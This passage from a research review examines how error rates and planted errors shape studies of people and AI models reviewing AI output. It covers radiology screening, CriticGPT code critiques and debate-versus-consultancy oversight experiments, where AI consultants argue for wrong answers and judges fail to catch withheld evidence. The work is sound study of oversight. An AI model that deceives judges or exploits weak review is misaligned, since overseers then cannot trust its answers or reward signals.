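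Feedback and disclosure therefore make judgments of participants' decisions fairer, for the reasons Hullman and colleagues give, but they also tie the results more closely to the error rate in the experiment. Researchers who provide either could add a second group with a different error rate and compare q1 and q0 directly. Two groups would still not show what happens when errors are very rare. None of these experiments measured people's catch rates at error rates of 1% or 2%, where a person might see no mistakes in a whole session.

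## Screening and labelling studies in which the target is rare

Researchers who study cancer screening and airport security have measured how well people find things that appear in at most one in a hundred cases. Their best-known result is the *prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched displays that loosely resembled the contents of luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) recounts that participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

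If people respond to wrong AI answers as they do to rare targets, reweighting the results of an experiment with many AI errors will overstate how many errors the same people would catch with a more accurate AI.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the effect to two changes in behaviour. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion, in signal detection theory), and they give up sooner when they haven't found anything. In the experiment, both the criterion and the time people took to answer "no target" varied with the target rate, while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

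Someone reviewing AI answers might notice an odd claim but let it pass because the AI is usually right, or they might never check the claim.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) proposed a less worrying explanation, that people miss rare targets because they get so used to pressing the "no target" key that they press it before they can stop themselves. Its 20 participants looked for tools among everyday objects in 1,400 displays. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could reverse their previous answer missed 4% and 10% at the same target rates, and the effect of target rate was no longer statistically significant.

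*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in harder searches the effect persists even when people can correct their answers or must confirm them, so hasty key presses don't explain it there. Such key presses could affect experiments with hundreds of quick trials, but they are unlikely to matter much when someone spends several minutes on an AI-written report.

### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

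Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

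The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

A researcher who had only the laboratory results and reweighted them to a cancer rate of 1% would have predicted that radiologists in the clinic would catch 88% of cancers, which is 18 percentage points too high. The predicted overall accuracy would have been 73%, when the clinic's figures imply 80%. The cancer-rich set therefore made the radiologists look better at finding cancer, but less accurate overall, than they were in the clinic.

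Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the cancer rate. They could not have made cancer common in the clinic without the radiologists noticing, and making it rare in the laboratory would have required thousands of healthy mammograms. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each case, so the 30% comes from 50 readings shared among the practice. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists would presumably try harder with what seemed to be real patients. But a false alarm in the laboratory did not send a healthy woman for more tests, so the readers may have felt freer to report anything suspicious, which could also have led to fewer misses and more false alarms.

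The radiologists adjusted much less than the ideal reviewer described earlier would have. Their laboratory results imply a d′ of about 1.8. At a cancer rate of 1%, an ideal reviewer with that d′ and the same priorities as in the laboratory would have caught only about 8% of the cancers, while the radiologists caught 70%. They may have cared far more about missing cancer when they thought the patients were real.

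Some studies have found no effect of rarity. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss more of the rarer lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which the disease rate did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy. However, that study's accuracy measure reflects how well readers can tell diseased cases from healthy ones, regardless of their criterion for calling a case diseased. Evans and colleagues note that a later analysis of the same data found a change in the readers' confidence ratings consistent with a stricter criterion.

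### How feedback changes the effect

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target rate of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. People's criterion for reporting a target was stricter at the lower rate, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change.

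The shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they got no feedback, although the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback at the end of each block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for it came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in workplaces where people rarely find out whether they were right.

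The average is probably somewhat too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Feedback probably matters because it shows people how rare the targets are, but they can also learn this in other ways. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but told participants whether targets would be common or rare, and participants still missed rare targets more often. Radiologists know from experience that most mammograms show no cancer.

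Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuum, such as faces ranging from threatening to harmless. When clear examples of a category became rare, people started to put more borderline items in that category. But in studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual effect without reversing it. Someone who judges whether AI summaries are misleading without ever learning the right answers might therefore become stricter about small distortions as serious ones become rare.

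### Advice from a computer

Kunar tested people who searched for cancer in sets of mammograms where it was rare, helped by *computer-aided detection* software, which marks areas that may contain a cancer. According to Kunar, the software has brought little benefit in clinics, partly because researchers usually test it on sets in which cancer is common.

In Kunar's two experiments, people without medical training looked at 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box simulated the software's advice. It marked 60 of the cancers correctly, appeared in the wrong place on 20, and did not appear on the other 20. It also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. The advice was therefore wrong on 26.5% of the images, mostly because of false alarms. Participants got no feedback on their answers in the main task.

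One experiment compared showing the box immediately with showing it after the person had given a first answer. People missed 29% of cancers when they saw the box immediately and 21% when they saw it later, with no significant difference in false alarms. Waiting helped mainly with cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Where the box was in the right place, waiting made people miss more cancers (11% rather than 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

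Kunar recommends showing the advice second in all clinical settings, but whether this helps depends on how often the software is right. If people kept responding the same way, and missing and misplaced boxes remained equally common, showing the box immediately would be better once the software correctly marked more than about 74% to 85% of cancers. The range reflects two ways of averaging the published miss rates. With software that marked 95% correctly, delaying the box would cause people to miss three or four more cancers in every hundred.

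Kunar's other experiment let people choose whether to see the AI's advice after their first answer, and they did so on only 34% of mammograms. They missed more cancers than when the advice appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

These experiments used a single cancer rate, so they can't show whether wrong advice does more harm when cancers are rarer. Kunar cites earlier work in which Drew and colleagues found that a misplaced cue in a simple letter search did more harm when targets were rare. This suggests that experiments with many targets may understate the harm from wrong advice as well as the number of misses.

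### Changing only the items with feedback

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who label images for training AI systems. The 290 participants used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which in this task meant cancerous. A third of the images came with feedback and counted towards the prizes, and the platform supposedly needed labels for the rest. Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback. They made up 20% of the images with feedback for some participants and 50% for others.

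When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, people missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the images they had to label and mistook 10–15% of the healthy cells for blasts. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, they missed fewer blasts and mistook more healthy cells for blasts, although the images they had to label did not differ.

This looks like a sensible response to the incentives. Participants could not tell in advance which images would count towards the prizes, so using a criterion that suited the scored images improved their chances of winning. The change also raised blasts from 20% to 30% of all the images people saw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of seeing more blasts.

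Asking several people may not solve the problem, because they may all share the same bias. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. The students missed 51% of the blasts on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give.

Another solution was to correct the answers afterwards. Some participants on the platform gave the probability that each cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using the images with known answers, averaged the judgments of nine people, and adjusted the averages again. With 20% blasts in both sets, this reduced misses to about 9% and false alarms to about 3%, compared with 28% misses when nine people voted yes or no. A team reviewing AI answers could similarly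 ask people how likely each answer is to be wrong, and decide later how high that probability must be to trigger a second check. To adjust the probabilities reliably, the team would need a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, with enough errors among them.

### Adding more targets

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. According to Chen and Howe, the bursts reduced misses on the rare-target trials to the level seen with common targets, but also increased false alarms. They also say the effect of a burst fades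 over a few dozen trials.

Chen and Howe tried to avoid this by spreading the extra targets throughout the task. They compared two ways of organising breast screening with the same workload. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went on *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the overall share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

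Chen and Howe's participants were mostly students. The targets were letters in one experiment and blurry discs that resembled tumours in the other. Catch trials seemed to help people find more targets in both experiments. With the discs, however, false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and people became no better at telling targets from the background. Chen and Howe advised against testing the method in clinics. They had only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

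Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had better results with a similar method. In their first experiment, 102 people searched for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays had a target. Adding 50 displays with a known target and feedback helped people find more of the ordinary targets, with no detectable rise in false alarms. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chen and Howe's results. People rarely mistake an L for a T once they look at it, so searching more thoroughly takes longer but adds few false alarms. If harmless items look like targets, people who become more willing to report a target will also raise more false alarms.

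The improvement did not extend to other kinds of target. When people looked for both Ts and Os but all the added trials contained the same letter, they found more of that letter and no more of the other. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this happened because the added trials drew people's attention towards shapes that resembled the more common added target. People did not examine more items overall. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself.

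Rarity may also affect each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who often sees an AI make arithmetic mistakes may be poor at spotting invented sources if they appear in only one answer in a thousand.

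### From tumours and weapons to wrong answers

A person reviewing an AI's work is looking for wrong outputs, which can be much more or less common than the rare disease or weapon that screeners look for. Suppose 1% of 10,000 mammograms show cancer, and an AI marks 90% of those and 5% of the healthy ones. It misses 10 cancers and wrongly marks 495 healthy cases, for an error rate of about 5%. The AI is wrong about roughly one in a thousand of the unmarked mammograms and 85% of the marked ones. The prevalence effect would therefore lead a reviewer to overlook the AI's missed cancers, but not its false alarms.

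The reviewer also sees advice that supports the wrong answer. An AI may give a confident and plausible explanation for its mistake, whereas a baggage screener is given no argument that a suitcase is safe. Kunar's red boxes come closest to this, but a misplaced box only draws attention away from the cancer. A written argument can also persuade a reviewer who has noticed a problem that it isn't one. But it could also help a careful reviewer if it contains a claim that is easy to disprove.

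The stricter criterion is the finding most likely to apply to AI review, because it appears in many kinds of task and an ideal reviewer would adopt it too. Gegoff and colleagues' results with the more detailed display also suggest this. Giving up early should also matter when reviewers choose how much of a long answer to check, but less when a wrong answer is obvious at a glance.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Evans and colleagues' 18-point gap depends on how hard the cancers were to see and on what the radiologists thought was at stake, so it can't serve as a general correction for experiments with too many AI errors. It is also unclear whether adding known errors would make reviewers better at catching an AI's own mistakes, though Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the added errors would need to closely resemble those mistakes.

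None of these studies varied how often an AI argued for a wrong answer while keeping the wrong answers the same. Researchers could do this by mixing the same 50 AI errors into a small set of answers for one group and a very large set for another, then comparing what share of the errors each group catches. At an error rate of 1%, the large set would contain 5,000 answers, so they would probably have to spread it across many people or, as Evans and colleagues did, across months of ordinary work.

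## Studies that plant errors in AI output

*Planted errors* are ones that researchers write or insert into AI output, and *natural errors* are ones the model made. Researchers who plant errors don't have to wait for the model to make them, know where each one is, and can include as many of each kind as they want. But the catch rate then applies to planted errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

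### Why researchers plant errors, and how planted errors differ

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models to critique ChatGPT's code and paid programmers to rate the critiques. On unaltered code, a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct, or may not notice a bug that the critique missed. Many programs also have no serious bug. When the researchers know that a program contains a particular bug, the rater only has to check whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed more about this than about a critique's overall quality.

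Realistic errors can be hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to delete single facts from notes of medical consultations. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The best of their eight basic AI judges scored the intact note above the altered one in 69% of pairs when the fact was completely gone, but in only 53% when the note still restated it (50% is chance). A study that uses only complete deletions therefore leaves out errors that are harder to detect.

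Natural errors may also be ones the reviewer would make. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invention. But when the same physicians wrote notes by hand, 21 of their 36 notes also left out what the AI had omitted. The paper takes this as a sign that the items weren't very important. Whatever the reason, people are unlikely to notice that something is missing if they wouldn't have written it themselves, but a researcher who plants an omission will probably choose something that most doctors would include.

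### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four (22%) contained a significant error. One misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies, one a possible blood clot and the other diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) in a child whose symptoms the draft attributed to a stomach bug.

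At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft without fixing the error.

Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. Five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis. The study apparently included two errors of each kind, which gives only about 40 decisions per kind, so a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The two kinds of error also overlap in this case, because a reply that attributes the symptoms to a stomach bug both omits the emergency and gives false reassurance.

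Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. The study used only one error rate, so it can't test this. It is also unclear whether that rate, 22%, is higher or lower than in real use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found at least one error in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages, but their broad list of errors included breaches of clinic workflow. Errors as serious as a missed emergency are presumably much rarer.

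Experience offers some protection against planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

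### Experts checking an AI's scores for teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also measured how often people objected to correct output. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each aspect, said how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors passed the researchers' checks. The experts were warned that the AI could be wrong but were not told about the planted scores.

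The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones. The catch rate depended on the size of the error:

| Gap between planted score and AI's original score | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The researchers could therefore have reported anything from 29% to 55% by planting the same number of errors but changing their size.

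They also kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video. This makes the test fairer, but it removes mistakes that the experts lack the knowledge to catch. One video wrongly placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, and all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The AI caught the mistake, but if it had praised the explanation instead, the experts would probably have agreed.

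The AI's own score was more than one point away from the reference answer on six of the 86 items that Dong and colleagues left unaltered. They excluded these six large errors from their analysis of catch rates. Twelve experts judged each of the six items, so the researchers could have compared 72 judgments of natural errors with the judgments of planted ones.

The low false-alarm rate is less reassuring when errors are rare. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong, and when an expert disagreed with the AI, the AI was wrong 59% of the time. With the same catch and false-alarm rates, that figure would fall to 25% if only about 7% of the scores were wrong, which is the AI's own rate of large errors.

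Experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, and 17% of the time after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had already scored the videos alone, so an expert who spotted a wrong AI score usually had no reason to change their own sound score. In a workplace where people only approve or reject the AI's score, they would have no earlier score of their own to keep.

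### Inserted and natural bugs in code

In an early study, McAleese and colleagues tested both planted and natural errors. For the planted set, programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural set contained ChatGPT's own bugs that a human reviewer had already caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

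Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones on both the inserted and the natural bugs, but by a considerably smaller margin on the natural ones. They preferred AI critiques more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and critiques from the trained model, CriticGPT, 63% of the time on the natural bugs.

The natural set favoured people, because a person had already found every bug in it. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, and one version learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. CriticGPT's drop on natural bugs therefore doesn't show that these bugs are harder for AI critics. Inserted bugs are also easy to point to, whereas OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

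A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also to invent a problem or object to something trivial. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by having the critic generate many critiques and varying how much weight they gave to length when choosing between them. Programmers who edited the AI's critiques invented fewer problems than the AI did alone, and on natural bugs they wrote more thorough critiques than programmers working without AI.

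Every program in both test sets had a known bug. Where bugs are rarer, a larger share of a critic's complaints will be false, as with the experts' objections to the AI's video scores.

Two further experiments used natural errors that were harder for people to find. In one, the researchers ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. In 24% of the cases where the critic flagged a problem, a second person agreed that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and persuasive but false critiques could have misled some reviewers.

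The other experiment used difficult programming-contest problems. Programmers saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had to say which was which. AI critiques did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and the AI critics could not spot the mistakes in its failed attempts. An evaluation with only inserted bugs would have missed this weakness in the critiques.

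### What later work on AI critics has found

Later developers have put more weight on avoiding false complaints. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI code reviewer designed to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false complaints, so that programmers will keep using it. They also tested how well it found bugs with less computation. Its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, so a test on human mistakes could overstate how well a reviewer with little computation finds bugs in AI-written code. Like McAleese and colleagues' natural set, the test included only bugs that people had already identified.

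AI reviewers can find natural errors that people miss. In *PRISM* (2026), one AI reviewer of research papers found 64% of a pool of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, as were at least 16.2% of those reported by another AI reviewer. AI reviewers can look almost perfect when tested on planted errors. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer caught nearly all the defects inserted into small diagrams of arguments, but also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams.

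AI reviewers are much worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers added two wrong entries to answer keys or removed two right ones, then had models review the keys. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries but only 10–15% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI, found a similar pattern in medical notes. Their eight basic judges told the flawed note from the intact one in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. It helped to have a model list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one, but the better of two versions of this method still caught only 37% of omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of intact notes.

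Omissions are common among natural errors. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, hospital records drafted by GPT-5.1 contained an average of 1.45 omissions, 0.62 inaccuracies and 0.24 fabrications, so 63% of the errors were omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who used an AI tool to summarise patients' charts also reported missing information more often than invented information. If an AI reviewer caught omissions and false statements at the rates reported in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, it would catch about 33–41% of the errors in the GPT-5.1 records. A study that planted only false statements would measure a catch rate of 71–86% for the same reviewer.

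### How a change in the kind of error can reverse a ranking

Suppose an AI writes 100 reports, of which 20 contain one wrong claim each. One reviewer reads every report and flags anything that looks odd, which catches 90% of obvious errors but only 20% of subtle ones. A second reviewer looks up a random 60% of the claims in each report, which catches 60% of both kinds. Each reviewer also wrongly rejects four of the 80 correct reports.

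| Errors in the set | Caught by reading | Caught by looking up claims | Accuracy with reading | Accuracy with looking up claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 obvious | 18 | 12 | 94% | 88% |
| 10 obvious, 10 subtle | 11 | 12 | 87% | 88% |
| 20 subtle | 4 | 12 | 80% | 88% |

The AI is wrong on 20% of the reports in every row, and neither reviewer changes how they work. Yet a researcher who planted obvious errors would recommend reading, and one who planted subtle errors would recommend looking up claims. The methods break even when 57% of the errors are obvious. To predict which method will do better, the researcher needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error and an estimate of how common each kind is in real use:

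overall catch rate = (share of errors that are obvious × catch rate for obvious errors) + (share that are subtle × catch rate for subtle errors)

### Using planted-error results to predict deployment

Planted errors are good evidence that a particular failure can happen. In Biro and colleagues' study, most physicians did not stop a dangerous reply when they had the chance, which is reason to worry about similar replies in clinics even if the error rate there is not 22%. When researchers randomly assign people to different review methods, planted errors can also show which method helps people catch more errors of the kind planted.

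The catch rate in these studies may be higher or lower than what reviewers would achieve in practice. People found McAleese and colleagues' inserted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones, while Dong and colleagues screened out errors that their experts might have been unable to recognise. At work, errors may also be rarer, and missing one may have real consequences.

Fox and colleagues also ran their AI judges on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which contained a verified natural omission. The flagging thresholds they had set using planted errors no longer worked. But after they recalibrated the single prompt that listed and checked facts, it still caught more omissions than the best basic judge, with half as many false alarms. The ranking of these two methods therefore carried over from planted to natural errors better than their measured performance did.

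A team that wants to predict its catch rate could have specialists check a random sample of the AI's real output, count the errors of each kind, and plant errors in the same proportions. The planted set would still leave out any kind of error that the specialists can't recognise. To reduce this problem, the team could include some natural errors found in other ways, such as through a patient's later diagnosis or a program's failure in use, and check whether reviewers catch them as often as the planted ones.

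## Oversight experiments in which the AI is assigned the wrong answer half the time

Some researchers assign an AI one of two answers at random and have it argue for that answer, whether or not it is right. Most experiments on debate, the best-known method of scalable oversight, have compared it with a single adviser who is assigned an answer in the same way and is therefore wrong half the time.

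### How debate and consultancy work

In *consultancy*, a judge chooses between two answers with help from one expert, called the consultant. A session usually goes like this:

1. The researchers pick a question that the judge can't easily answer alone, with one right and one wrong answer.
2. They assign one of the two answers to the consultant at random.
3. The consultant argues for that answer, and the judge asks questions over several rounds.
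4. The judge chooses an answer, without knowing whether the consultant argued for the right one.

In *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers and can attack each other's claims before the judge decides. Supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, in which case an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

Random assignment fixes the consultant's error rate at 50%, however much the consultant knows, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%. If the AI chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%. A judge can't use this strategy in a debate, because they hear a case for both answers and have to choose one.

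With two possible answers, a consultancy score has a simple meaning:

accuracy = 50% + (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)/2

A score of 74% means the judge accepted right answers 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The score doesn't measure how trusting the judge was overall, which has no effect on accuracy at an error rate of 50% but a large effect at lower ones.

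### Skilled and unskilled liars

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The experts had the full story and could show the judge short, verified quotations from it. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debating team, took turns as experts and judges, and GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions. A single consultant could write twice as much per round as each of the two debaters, so that judges saw the same amount of argument in consultancy as in debate.

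| Experts | Debate | Consultancy | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% is inferred from the other figures, on the assumption that human consultants were right in half of their sessions.)

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points. Judges did badly when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, often because the consultant withheld passages that would have shown it was wrong. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

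GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who catch the AI in a clumsy lie know its answer is wrong, while judges who catch no lie may still doubt an honest consultant. There were only 76 of these sessions, so the 13-point difference could be due to chance. But if the explanation is right, it limits what the experiment can show about natural errors, because judges can't catch an AI in a lie when it is wrong by mistake.

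The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. The researchers added consultancy several months after starting to collect debates, and the participants changed over that time. Judges also learned the right answer after every session, so they could notice that consultants were wrong about half the time and become suitably suspicious.

### More persuasive experts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories but only AI experts. To make an expert more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model to select the most convincing one. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions. The results were:

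| Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers gave right and wrong consultants equal weight when they calculated these scores. The 54% for AI judges means that they accepted right answers only eight points more often than wrong ones, but it doesn't show how often they accepted either. Judges would score 54% if they were correct 58% of the time with a right consultant and 50% with a wrong one, or if they were correct 98% and 10% of the time. If the consultant were wrong on only a tenth of the questions, the first judges would score 57% and the second 89%. Debate's 76% would look much better than consultancy with the first judges, but worse with the second.

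Khan and colleagues also found that as experts became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is encouraging for debate, since future AI systems will probably be more persuasive. The decline in consultancy, however, could depend on the error rate. Suppose better arguments make judges accept right answers 3 points more often and wrong answers 15 points more often. Accuracy then falls by 6 points when the consultant is wrong half the time. When the consultant is wrong less than about 17% of the time, accuracy rises, even though judges still accept wrong answers 15 points more often, because the improvement on right answers outweighs that harm.

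The researchers' analysis of the human judges' mistakes lets us estimate their accuracy separately for consultants arguing for the right answer and the wrong one. In 74% of the consultancies that people got wrong, they could not get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In another 13%, a consultant with the right answer chose poor quotations. Between 74% and 87% of the mistakes therefore happened with wrong consultants. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, people were correct 89–94% of the time with a right consultant and 62–67% of the time with a wrong one.

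### Consultants who are usually right

The table below reweights the consultancy scores for lower error rates. The debate scores stay the same because judges in these debates always heard a case for both answers.

| Experiment | Consultancy, 50% errors | 20% | 5% | Debate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 74% | 82% | 87% | 84% | 14% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 77% | 75% | 78% | 31% |
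| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 78% | 84–88% | 88–93% | 88% | 3–19% |
| Judge who always accepts | 50% | 80% | 95% | | |

With skilled human liars, debate is better than consultancy when the consultant is wrong more than about 14% of the time, but with GPT-4 it is better when the error rate is below 31%. Neither break-even rate is at all precise, because the published differences are small. The ten-point advantage that Khan and colleagues found for debate would shrink to at most about four points at an error rate of 20%, and might disappear.

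If the consultant is wrong 5% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is more accurate than the judges in any of these experiments. Real judges would presumably come to trust such a consultant more, so the reweighted figures probably understate their accuracy and overstate how many wrong answers they would catch.

### Letting the AI choose its answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. In *open debate*, one debater argues for the answer it believes and an opponent defends the other answer. The consultants and debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were AI models, most of them weaker. The questions came from nine collections, including ones on mathematics, logic, science with images, and stories the judge couldn't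 read.

When the researchers assigned the answers, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped most judges when the experts had an article that the judge couldn't see. Otherwise it made little or no difference, except that it made the strongest judge less accurate on text questions with no hidden article.

To study open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. The consultant's error rate therefore dropped from 50% to between 12% and 29%.

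Debate's advantage in overall accuracy disappeared. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. (The researchers corrected these results after first publishing them, mainly by raising the accuracy of open consultancy.)

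The separate results for right and wrong answers explain why. Judges were somewhat more accurate in open consultancy when the AI had chosen the right answer, but far more accurate in open debate when it had chosen the wrong one. If debate lowered accuracy by 5 points on right answers and raised it by 30 on wrong ones, for example, the two formats would be equally accurate overall at an error rate of 14%, which is close to the model's actual error rate on text questions.

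Kenton and colleagues also report that judges in open consultancy found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge who accepts 90% of all answers, right or wrong, would still score 80% with a consultant that is wrong 12% of the time.

Which result matters more depends on how the judge's decisions will be used. Someone who wants answers today might reasonably prefer open consultancy. But scalable oversight is also meant to produce a training signal, with the AI rewarded when the judge approves its answer. If judges approve right and wrong answers equally often, the rewards don't favor right answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore put more weight on how judges did when the AI was wrong, where open debate was clearly better. They did not train any models this way, so the experiment doesn't test how an AI would respond to the rewards.

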